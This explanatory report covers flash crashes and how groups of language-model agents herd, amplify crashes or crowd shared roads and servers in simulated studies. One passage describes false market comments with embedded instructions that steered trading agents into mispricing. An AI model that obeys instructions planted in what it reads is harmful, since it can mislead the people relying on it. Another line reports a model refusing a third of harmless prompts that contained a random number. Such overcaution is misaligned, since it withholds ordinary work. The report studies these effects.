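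Golub and his colleagues studied the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011 and linked about two-thirds of the very short crashes to sweep orders. A single order could have caused each of those crashes, so a crash's short duration is poor evidence that machines were reacting to each other. Their finding doesn't rule out crowding, because they could not trace every crash to a sweep order, and several traders may send sweep orders in response to the same signal.

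### Do fast traders make extreme moves worse?

Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues (2018) tested this on 40 large US shares, using Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 that identified trades by high-frequency firms. They examined the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes, about 45,000 in all. On average, the high-frequency firms traded against these moves, buying from other traders when the price was falling and selling to them when it was rising. The study found little evidence that the firms had caused the moves.

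When several shares had extreme moves at the same time, however, the fast firms took more liquidity from the market than they supplied. Limits on risk are a likely reason. A firm that buys one falling share can offset the risk with others, but if it trades in 40 shares and all of them are falling, its purchases add up to one large bet on a recovery. It may then have to stop buying or start selling.

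The Treasury and sterling crashes fit this pattern only loosely. Fast firms kept posting orders in the 2014 Treasury crash, when the whole market for US government debt was moving, and they helped to replace the banks in the 2016 sterling crash. The sample also consists mostly of disturbances much smaller than these crashes. A trading day has 2,340 ten-second intervals, so by this definition each share has an extreme move about twice a day.

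## What happens when language models trade in one market?

The trading programs in the crashes described so far followed fixed rules, such as selling 9% of trading volume. An agent built on a language model instead reads a description of the market, often with news attached, and writes an order. Researchers have begun to place many of these agents in one simulated market, mainly to test whether they all trade the same way at once and whether a falling price makes them sell.

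If every agent sells because of the same headline, the selling stops when they run out of shares, but when agents sell because the price is falling, their sales can lower it further and trigger more selling.

### Mistakes that do not cancel out

A crowd of traders can price a share well even if each of them is often wrong, provided their mistakes are independent and cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether this holds for language models. They split each agent's order into two parts:

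order = λ × (true value − price) + r

λ measures how strongly the agent trades to close the gap between the price and the true value. The remainder, r, covers everything else that affects the order, such as a recent price trend or an analyst's opinion.

Suppose there are N agents, each remainder has variance σ², and the remainders of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

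[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The part divided by N shrinks as more agents join, but the other part, ρσ², stays the same, so it sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies ρ is about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance of the average, ρ = 0.48 | Variance if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|
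| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

On these figures, even a million agents would average out their mistakes only slightly better than two independent traders.

Ross and colleagues tested seven language models on 64 market scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model for each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left for each of the 21 pairs of models.

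More capable models had more similar remainders. The two measures of capability were a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A pair's average capability and whether the same company made both models together explained 48% of the variation in how strongly their remainders correlated when capability was measured by Arena rating, and 58% when it was measured by MMLU-Pro score. Having the same maker had no significant effect.

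There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would. The remainder also isn't always a mistake. Two good models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's view will have similar remainders, while a weak model may just answer more erratically. Finally, the floor depends on σ² as well as ρ, but the reported regressions cover only the correlation. A better model's remainders could be more correlated with its rivals' but smaller, which might lower the floor.

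The correlation itself is less surprising. Ross and colleagues cite two studies of agreement among language models, neither about trading. In a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on about 60% of wrong answers. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that agreement rose with capability.

If models from different companies make similar mistakes, using several of them helps less than one might hope. Suppose agents built on the same model have a correlation of 0.5 and agents built on different models have one of 0.3. With k equally common models in a large market, about one pair of agents in k shares a model, so the average correlation is

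0.3 + (0.5 − 0.3)/k

The figure is 0.40 with two models and 0.32 with ten, and it never falls below 0.3 however many models are added. Some of the remaining similarity may have nothing to do with how companies train models. Ross and colleagues attribute most of the similarity between different models in their market simulation to identical starting portfolios, which made agents run out of cash or shares at about the same time.

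### The same agents with good and bad information

That simulation had one stock and lasted 100 rounds. The stock's true value was $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. Each agent saw the price, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The other participants were noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and a market maker with a fixed spread of 0.5%. The price moved in proportion to net buying per trader.

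All the agents in a run used the same model. As agents replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value:

| Model | Gap sensitivity, λ | Average pricing error with only AI traders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

For comparison, a price stuck at $100 would be wrong by about $10 on average. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models but priced the share worst, because it traded the most cautiously. The task was easy for the agents, since they had an estimate of the share's value and the noise traders knew nothing. Still, the agents' similarity helped here, because agents that all buy when a share is too cheap correct the price quickly.

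Ross and colleagues then gave every agent the same eight market comments each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, every non-zero order still moved the price towards the true value. In another version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed estimate was 25 to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. The proportion of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. The pricing error grew with the share of AI traders and reached five to seven times the baseline when every trader was an AI.

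The paper identifies this baseline as a market with only noise traders, which is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. Noise traders can't follow the jumps in value, so their average error should be at least about $10. Five times that is $50, but an agent that fully believed the false comments would undervalue a $120 share by at most $36. Either the agents pushed the price well past the level the comments implied, or the multiple refers to a lower baseline. The direction of the result is the same either way.

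The false comments contained instructions, so the experiment partly tests whether models obey instructions in the text they read. It was also designed so that all agents would share the same mistake, which means it shows how much harm a shared false belief could do, but not how often agents would form one by themselves. The outcome was not a flash crash either, because the comments continued in every round and there was no reason for the price to recover.

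### Hundreds of agents after a shock

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated something closer to one. They first measured how three models trade. Each model held 300 shares and received each of 108 market descriptions three times. The descriptions varied the price change over the last five minutes, whether the position had already lost 3%, and whether there was an unsourced report that the company was under investigation.

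| Model | With the headline | Without the headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Sold in 77% of cases | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Sold in all cases | Sold after large falls if the position had lost money, in 89% of cases after a 6% fall |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Sold in all cases | Bought after falls in up to 67% of cases with a new position, but sold in up to 33% with a losing one |

When the models sold on the headline, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. They responded similarly to bad news but differently to falling prices. Selling because prices are falling can create a feedback loop, since the sales push prices lower and prompt more selling. Luna could help start a crash but would not add to one already under way, while DeepSeek could do both.

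Responses to the false AP tweet of 2013 varied more. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases, while Luna nearly always held, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the tweet referred only to "the President", but in 28% when it named Obama, as the original did. Most of Gemini's other answers to the original wording mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Replaying famous events can therefore make a model look more careful than it is.

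Wang and Saxena used these measured decisions to run up to 800 agents in a market for one share that was always worth $100. There was no order book. Every second, a formula set the price:

price change = impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The price impact started at $0.0004 a share and rose to as much as five times that when prices had been volatile over the last minute, to simulate a thinning order book. Value traders, who knew the share was worth $100, bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price fell below $100.

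It is possible to work out roughly what this market does without running it. If someone sells s shares a second for long enough, the price falls until the value traders buy s shares a second, so

fall in dollars ≈ s / 80

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, implies a fall of $2.50, and the price in the simulation fell 2.6%. Wang and Saxena also simulated a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, chosen to resemble the 2010 flash crash. That rate of 733 shares a second implies a fall of $9.17, and the simulated price fell 9.2%.

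They then added agents with 300 shares each. Each agent made one decision every 240 seconds, with the agents' decisions staggered. TradingAgents, a popular free trading system in which several AI agents confer, needed roughly that long to make one decision in its fastest setting.

Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the 9.2% fall to 17.3%, and adding 800 deepened it to 23.7%. Without agents, the market absorbed the smaller sale and fell only 2.6%, but with 300 DeepSeek agents the same sale led to a crash of at least 5% in 94% of runs. Gemini agents made the larger crash only a little worse, and Luna agents did not affect it.

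These percentages are less certain than they look because they are based on only nine answers for each market state. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the proportion of small sales that 300 DeepSeek agents turned into crashes ranged from 40% to 100%. The result for the larger crash with 400 agents varied less, from 15.8% to 18.1%.

### Why faster decisions made the crash deeper

The share price fell further, by 35.9%, when DeepSeek agents made a decision every 60 seconds instead of every 240. Faster decisions could have limited the fall if the agents had noticed sooner that the share was cheap, but they noticed their own losses sooner instead.

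The rule for steady selling explains most of this. Together, 400 agents hold 120,000 shares. If they all sell within one round of decisions, a shorter round means they sell more shares per second, and the resulting price drop adds to the 9.2% drop that the outside seller causes.

| Time between decisions | Shares sold a second | Fall from the agents' sales | Estimated total | Total in the simulation |
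|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 500 | 6.3% | 15.5% | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 1,000 | 12.5% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 2,000 | 25.0% | 34.2% | 35.9% |

The agents sell the same number of shares in each row, but the value traders have less time to buy them, so the price must fall further to attract enough buying. The large seller of May 2010 also sold far faster than in its earlier sale.

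Orders can also bunch together by chance. If 200 agents sold steadily after the false headline, the price should fall by about 3%. In the simulation, it fell by at least 5% in 92% of runs with DeepSeek agents, probably because several agents' orders to sell their whole positions sometimes arrived within a few seconds. When each agent split its sale into two equal orders, at most 17% of runs crashed, and with four orders none did. With 400 agents, every run crashed even when they split their orders.

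Spreading decisions over a longer time also raised the number of agents needed for a crash. In the main simulation, the agents acted at different moments within the same four-minute cycle. In another version, each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, so the sales after a headline were less concentrated. This reduced the proportion of runs that crashed with 400 agents from 100% to 13%. With 600 agents, 97% of runs still crashed because the agents sold too fast for the value traders to keep up.

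Mixing the three models reduced the damage only where they behaved differently. After the larger outside shock, selling lowered the price by 12.8% in the mixed market, compared with 17.3% with DeepSeek agents alone, because the Luna agents did not join the selling. After the headline, which made all three models sell, every run with 400 agents still crashed.

Giving the agents different instructions also had mixed effects. Wang and Saxena told some to act as patient savers and others as value investors, retirees, day traders or momentum traders, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The mix made crashes after the headline rare with 200 DeepSeek agents but certain with 400. It also made Luna agents dangerous in a falling market for the first time, because the momentum traders among them sold as the price dropped.

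They also checked whether their lookup table of earlier answers was causing the crash. Luna itself decided for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents had already moved. Nine of ten runs with 200 agents crashed, as did all five with 400, the same counts as with the table.

### Halts, stop-losses and exchange pauses

Wang and Saxena tested several controls against the same three shocks. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall, without waiting for the language model to decide. Another, a loss limit, stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. A third required a second source before agents could act on a headline. Wang and Saxena separately tested the pause that US exchanges use for large shares.

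| Control, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Fall after false headline | Fall after small sale | Fall after large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that stops trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

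The freeze worked against all three shocks because it depended only on the price. Checking headlines did nothing when the agents were reacting to a price fall. Even against false news, the market still crashed in 88% of runs if the check failed for half of the 400 agents.

The loss limit helped because it left the agent holding its shares, whereas a stop-loss order at the same 3% level sells them. With stop-losses, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The cause was the chain of triggered sales described earlier, this time with hundreds of investors using the same trigger. The stop-loss sales went through the broker, so the freeze did not block them.

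The exchange pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. If the price slides evenly from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average falls to $96.80 and the lower limit to $91.96. The price has then fallen 8% without reaching the limit, because the limit has fallen too. In the larger, faster crash, trading paused about twice per run, which removed roughly half of the agents' extra damage.

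The freeze can also be triggered without a shock, because the agents' own trades can move the price enough to set it off. In an hour with no shock, it stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. It also relies on buyers who are exempt from it. The value traders in the simulation always know the share is worth $100 and start buying at once, whereas in May 2010 the fundamental buyers arrived only after the worst of the fall. With buyers that late, a freeze would still have reduced the selling, but the price might have recovered much more slowly.

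Wang and Saxena also tested whether it is unfair to stop investors from selling when the bad news is true, by letting the real value fall by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value. As a result, many investors sold for less than they could have got by waiting. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

### What the simulation leaves out

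No agent in this market posts or cancels bids. The formula makes the price more sensitive after volatile minutes, but no market maker decides to leave, and no queue of orders can empty. The simulation therefore covers heavy selling into a thinning market but gives little evidence about whether AI market makers would withdraw. Withdrawal may matter more in a crash than heavy selling does, since sterling in 2016 fell furthest after the bids had gone.

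The agents are also large compared with the market. At $100 a share, each holds $30,000 of the same stock, so 400 agents hold $12 million. Selling that amount over ten minutes moves the simulated price as much as it might move the stock of a thinly traded company. Crashing a deeper market takes proportionally more agents. Wang and Saxena found that, after the headline, 1,500 agents crashed a market five times as deep in every run.

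They compare this with Robinhood, a US broker for small investors, which by September 2026 reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents. Fifteen hundred accounts is only 1% of those, but to cause such a crash, all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock in similar amounts and follow models that react alike. There are enough accounts for a crash to be possible in a smaller company's shares, but the comparison doesn't show that one is likely.

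### Less herding than among people

An experiment at the US Federal Reserve seems to support the opposite conclusion. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 study in which 32 finance professionals took turns trading an asset of unknown value. Each trader received a private hint about whether the value was high or low and could see what earlier traders had done. Herding here means ignoring one's own hint to follow the others.

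Four language models traded in line with their private hints in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment. The professionals had done so in 46 to 51%. The models ignored their hints and acted on other people's trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

The models relied too much on their own hints. Earlier trades contain information about other traders' hints, so following the crowd is sometimes the best choice. Hansen and Lee's added guidance on maximizing profit made the models follow the crowd more often when doing so was profitable, though still not often enough. A firm that tuned a model for profit could therefore make it herd more.

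Small changes in presentation had large effects. The original study used neutral colours for the hints. When Hansen and Lee used red for a likely high value and green for a likely low one, reversing their usual meaning, the models rarely made the rational choice. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. All are well behind the models of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

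These results are consistent with the simulated crashes. In the Federal Reserve experiment, each agent had its own hint. After a false headline, hundreds of agents have the same hint, so those that trust their own information all sell together, which economists call spurious herding. Agents that ignore the crowd would probably be less likely to inflate a bubble by chasing other investors, but they would be no safer when they all read the same false report.

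### Why the kind of AI matters

Investors can also cause a crisis by withdrawing money because they expect others to withdraw. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates this for a mutual fund. The fund has to sell investments early to repay investors who leave, which reduces what is left for those who stay. Everyone should leave if the fund's investments are weak enough and stay if they are strong enough. In between, leaving makes sense only if many others leave.

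The paper compares language models with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error, updating its estimate of each action's payoff after every result. In the middle range, the Q-learning programs settled on a common rule and all left or all stayed. The language models, even with identical instructions, made different predictions about what others would do, so some left and some stayed.

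Anand and colleagues then added a chance that the fund's investment would fail, without changing its average return. The language models calculated that the average was the same and hardly changed their behaviour, but the Q-learning programs began to withdraw even from funds with strong investments.

An example shows why. Suppose leaving the fund always pays $1.00, while staying pays $1.25 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.125. A program that has correctly learned this average moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new result. After one failure, its estimate for staying drops to

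0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.90

That is less than $1.00, so the program leaves from then on. Because it rarely stays again, it rarely gets the good results that would correct its estimate. The researchers call this the hot stove effect, after someone who burns a hand once and then avoids every stove. If many programs learn this way, they can all leave a fund that is sound.

Language models became easier to predict when each received a slightly different private signal about the fund's investments. They then formed similar expectations about one another and mostly followed the cutoff for leaving or staying that economic theory predicts. With the false headline, by contrast, giving agents the same information made them act alike. Those agents needed to judge only the news, whereas agents in the fund had to guess what the others would do, and the same facts supported more than one reasonable guess.

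Hansen and Lee cite simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and a colleague in which trading programs that learn by trial and error came to coordinate their trades and earned more than they would under competition. Such programs hold back from trading fully on what they know, which makes prices less accurate. This might go unnoticed for years because it doesn't cause a crash. Regulators therefore can't assume that all AI traders pose the same danger.

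### How much AI trades now

Most financial firms still use AI agents to help people decide. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms and reported in October 2026 that 80% used agents to support decisions under human control, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Some 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Firms could report more than one kind of agent. The figures cover financial services in general, so the proportion of firms that let agents trade freely could be lower still.

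Surveys also differ a good deal. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* cites one by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms used agentic AI. Neither survey measures how much of the trading in a given share comes from agents that use similar models and news, which is what matters most for a crash. The Robinhood accounts suggest that small investors may be delegating trades faster than large institutions.

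The Bank of England has become more concerned over the past year. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, raised the subject in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025 he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as a possible future risk.

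The committee warned in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) that the risks could grow quickly as firms expanded their use of advanced AI. It asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. On 11 November, Hall gave a speech, which the Bank of England published as *Principals and Agents*. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity.

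In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026), the committee wrote that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter, the committee thinks many agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments so fast that firms and regulators would have little time to react, even if each agent did what its owner intended. The committee believes the most important financial functions still make only limited use of agents. It wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority, and Breeden has proposed some.

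The Bank is also running its own tests. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was working with other countries' authorities to study how agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding. Project Logos, a joint project with the innovation arm of the BIS, will put AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in simulated markets. Portfolio managers mostly take liquidity that others offer. Unless the project also includes AI market makers that can cancel their orders, it won't show whether such market makers would keep their orders in place in a falling market.

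## What happens when AI agents share a resource without a price?

In the simulated markets of the last section, a low price eventually attracted buyers. Roads, servers and wireless channels often have no price that moves with demand. Their users only find out that too many others made the same choice when traffic slows or a server rejects their requests.

Game theorists call this a congestion game, in which an option gets worse for each user as more choose it. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that each has at least one Nash equilibrium, which here is a division of users among the options where nobody can gain by switching alone. Users always reach such a division if they switch one at a time and only when switching helps them. AI agents that read the same report and decide at the same moment may never reach one.

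### The El Farol bar

The economist Brian Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, knowing only how many went in past weeks. The evening is worth it only if fewer than 60 come. No forecast that everybody shares can be right, because all 100 will go if they expect a quiet night and stay home if they expect a crowd.

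Arthur simulated people who forecast in different ways. Each had a handful of rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance never settled, but it averaged 60. Regular cycles soon disappeared because people who noticed a cycle acted against it. Zambrano (2004) showed mathematically that attendance in the simulation resembles the game's equilibria, in which everyone goes with some probability. Attendance therefore looks random, even though nothing in the simulation is random after it starts. Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalized the problem as the Minority Game in 1997.

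Arthur left readers to work out what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. Everyone would act on the same forecast, so attendance would always be 0 or 100. Agents that all run on the same language model come close to this case, though their answers still vary somewhat by chance.

### Correcting too much

Suppose 100 drivers choose each morning between two identical roads, and 66 of them take road A. That is 16 more than half, so 16 drivers should move to road B. If g times that number move, then

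next excess = (1 − g) × current excess

| g | Drivers on road A on four successive days |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66, 58, 54, 52 |
| 1 | 66, 50, 50, 50 |
| 1.5 | 66, 42, 54, 48 |
| 2 | 66, 34, 66, 34 |
| 3 | 66, 18, 100, 0 |

When g is below 1, the crowd shrinks gradually. When g is between 1 and 2, more drivers move than necessary, so the crowd switches roads each day but still shrinks. At exactly 2, it switches roads each day without ever shrinking, and above 2 the swings grow until all the drivers are on one road.

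Each driver chooses only whether to switch, not the value of g. To balance a 66:34 split, 16 of the 66 drivers on road A should switch. If half of the 66 switch instead, g is just over 2. To balance a 52:48 split, only 2 of the 52 should switch, so if half do, g is 13. Drivers who respond to which road is faster, but not to how much faster, will therefore overshoot most when the roads are nearly balanced.

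### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran this game with 50 agents, each a separate call to OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini. If n of the N agents take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80n/N minutes

If the agents split evenly, each trip takes 60 minutes, and if all 50 take the same road, each trip takes 100 minutes. If p is the fraction of agents on one road, the average trip takes 60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes. Agents that flipped coins would average 60.8 minutes, since chance rarely produces an exactly even split.

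Ezaki and colleagues varied only the daily broadcast and ran each version ten times, with each run lasting 60 days. Every agent knew the rules, which road it had taken on each of the previous five days, and how long each trip took. Its instructions were to consider how others might react to the same information.

| Daily broadcast | Average trip | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before |
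|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes | 69% |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 64 minutes | 54% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 95 minutes | 4% |

Without a broadcast, the agents overcorrected. One run began with a random split of 21:29, which became 29:21 the next day. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched, and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which produced a split of 2:48. A net move of 4 agents would have balanced the roads, but the net move was 27, so g was 6.75. From then on, nearly every agent changed roads every day. The agents had no common message to follow, but all those on the slow road had the same bad experience.

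The warning had the opposite effect. About 96% of the agents stayed on one road day after day, apparently because each expected the others to switch to the empty one. In a sample of 2,750 explanations from one run, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although a model's stated reasons are not proof of how it chose.

This crowding is not an equilibrium, because an agent would gain by switching roads alone. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the trip takes 95.2 minutes on the crowded road. An agent that switched would be the fourth on the emptier road and would need only 26.4 minutes. The agents hardly ever switched. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in every one. In smaller groups of 20, even the rare agent that tried the emptier road and had a fast trip went back to the crowded road the next day.

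The averages of 96 and 95 minutes are close because the split between the roads is about equally lopsided in both cases. When 96% of agents choose yesterday's emptier road, the crowd switches roads every day, and when 4% do, it stays where it is. In the overreaction formula, g is about 2 when the crowd switches and about 0 when it stays.

The plain tip worked well because slightly more than half of the agents happened to follow it, so its success isn't evidence that they had learned to balance the roads. When Ezaki and colleagues made the information more accurate by adding yesterday's travel times to the tip, 82% of the agents followed it, the crowd began to swing from road to road, and the average trip rose from 64 to 80 minutes.

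### Warning only some of the agents

Too many agents took the emptier road when they were given travel times, and too few took it when they were given the warning, so Ezaki and colleagues tried mixing the messages. In groups of 20, they gave some agents the tip and warning and gave the rest travel times.

| Agents warned, out of 20 | Average trip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 65 minutes |
| 10 | 69 minutes |
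| 15 | 80 minutes |
| 20 | 95 minutes |

The best fraction follows roughly from how each message works alone. About 70% of agents with travel times choose the emptier road, and about 4% of warned agents do. If a fraction w receives the warning, half of all agents choose the emptier road when

0.70(1 − w) + 0.04w = 0.50, which gives w ≈ 0.30

The groups remained less balanced than this calculation predicts, partly because mixing the messages changed how agents behaved. An operator would also have to measure both response rates for each model, and again after each update. Sending the plain tip to everyone gave an equally short trip with this model and would have been simpler.

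### Other models and other formats

The warning had less effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash than on GPT-5.4 mini, because they were already avoiding the emptier road when they received only the tip. In both models, the warning cut the fraction that chose the emptier road from about a quarter to 13%, but it added only 3 to 5 minutes to the average trip. Neither model stayed on one road as persistently as GPT-5.4 mini.

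Reasoning before answering helped one model and hurt another. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes when it reasoned first and about 92 when it did not. Agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting also averaged about 92 minutes, because they kept crowding onto one road even when given only the plain tip. They seem to have worked out for themselves that others might follow the tip, so a stronger model can suffer the warning's harmful effect without being given the warning.

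The format of the information can matter too. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 17 agents stood at points on an imaginary circle and chose whether to step forward, step back or stay, with no instruction to line up. GPT agents lined up in all 12 runs when the software described the others' positions with a few summary statistics, and in none when it listed the fraction of agents in each of 24 sectors. Claude agents did the reverse when the steps were large. Changing the format of a status report might therefore change how a whole group behaves, and tests on a single agent wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

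### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the road game in groups of 20 over 40 days, with a bonus for short trips. Groups that received travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and groups that received the tip and warning averaged 61.8. Choosing roads by coin flip would average 62.0 minutes in a group of this size. GPT agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 minutes with the tip and warning.

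People did well because they consistently made different choices from one another. Some nearly always took the recommended road, others nearly always avoided it, and overall people took it 51% of the time. With the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents followed the recommendation on fewer than one day in ten, compared with 11 of 120 people.

Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents, and all of them received the tip and warning. The people knew that some drivers were AI, but not how many.

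| AI agents among 20 drivers | Average trip, everyone | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, they took it 91% of the time. If all 15 agents use one road, the best the five people can do for the group is to take the other, which gives an average travel time of 70 minutes. The actual average was 71. People probably learned which road to take from their own travel times, since they guessed that 63 to 69% of drivers were AI whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75%.

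Their role resembles that of bargain hunters in a falling market, and they too gained from others' mistakes. With 10 agents, the group's average was nearly as good as with 5, but the agents' trips took over nine minutes longer than the people's. Anyone who checked only the average would miss that the agents' owners were worse off.

Ezaki and colleagues ran the human and all-AI games at different times and with different incentives, which weakens the comparison between them. All the agents were also prompted to consider other drivers' reactions, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip. Nobody has yet tested groups that mix different models on these roads, so it is unclear how much mixing them would help.

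### A recovered server that nobody uses, and then everybody

On the roads, agents could reach a good outcome by ignoring the broadcast and flipping coins. The problem is harder when a server in a computing service fails and recovers, because agents need to find out about the recovery and then avoid all rushing to the same server. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied both steps.

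Each of 16 agents had one job to finish within four rounds. Server B could complete two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds and could then complete six per round, but the status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable. In 1,152 decisions by GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, agents that had so far sent requests only to B never tried A. When agents were given both a 69-word explanation that A might recover and a report showing when each figure was measured, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents tried A.

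To study the rush separately, Ezaki and colleagues set up a final round with nine unfinished jobs and a record showing that someone had just used A successfully. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the servers complete

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs

Sending seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. Four of the five models tested sent nearly every request to A, which completed about six jobs and left B idle. This was again not an equilibrium, because an agent that joined the other eight at A had a 6 in 9 chance of success, while an agent that chose B alone would have been certain to succeed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

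The agents couldn't see each other's choices, so they weren't copying each other. They had identical instructions and information, and therefore the same probability of choosing A. If their choices are otherwise independent, such agents can achieve an average of at most 7.40 jobs, when each chooses A with a probability of about 74%. Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine jobs remained did not spread out their requests overall.

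Giving each agent a random number, with no explanation of what it was for, did help some models. Ezaki and colleagues compared groups whose nine agents got different numbers with groups whose agents all got the same one. Both versions had 24 groups and used the same set of numbers overall, so only the grouping of the numbers differed.

| Model | Jobs completed, no number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
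|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol sent almost the same number of requests to A whether the agents shared a number or had different ones (160 and 158 out of 216), but which agents sent them differed. In a related test, Sol never chose B with a number below 0.7 and usually chose it with a higher one. So most of the nine agents go to B together when they share a high number, but they split between the servers when their numbers differ.

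This makes different inputs a promising but unreliable remedy. Haiku ignored the numbers, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in a third of cases when its prompt contained one. An explicit rule was more reliable for Sol and Haiku. When told to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, both obeyed exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because the number of agents below 0.22 varied by chance. A scheduler that assigned each job to a server could avoid this variation.

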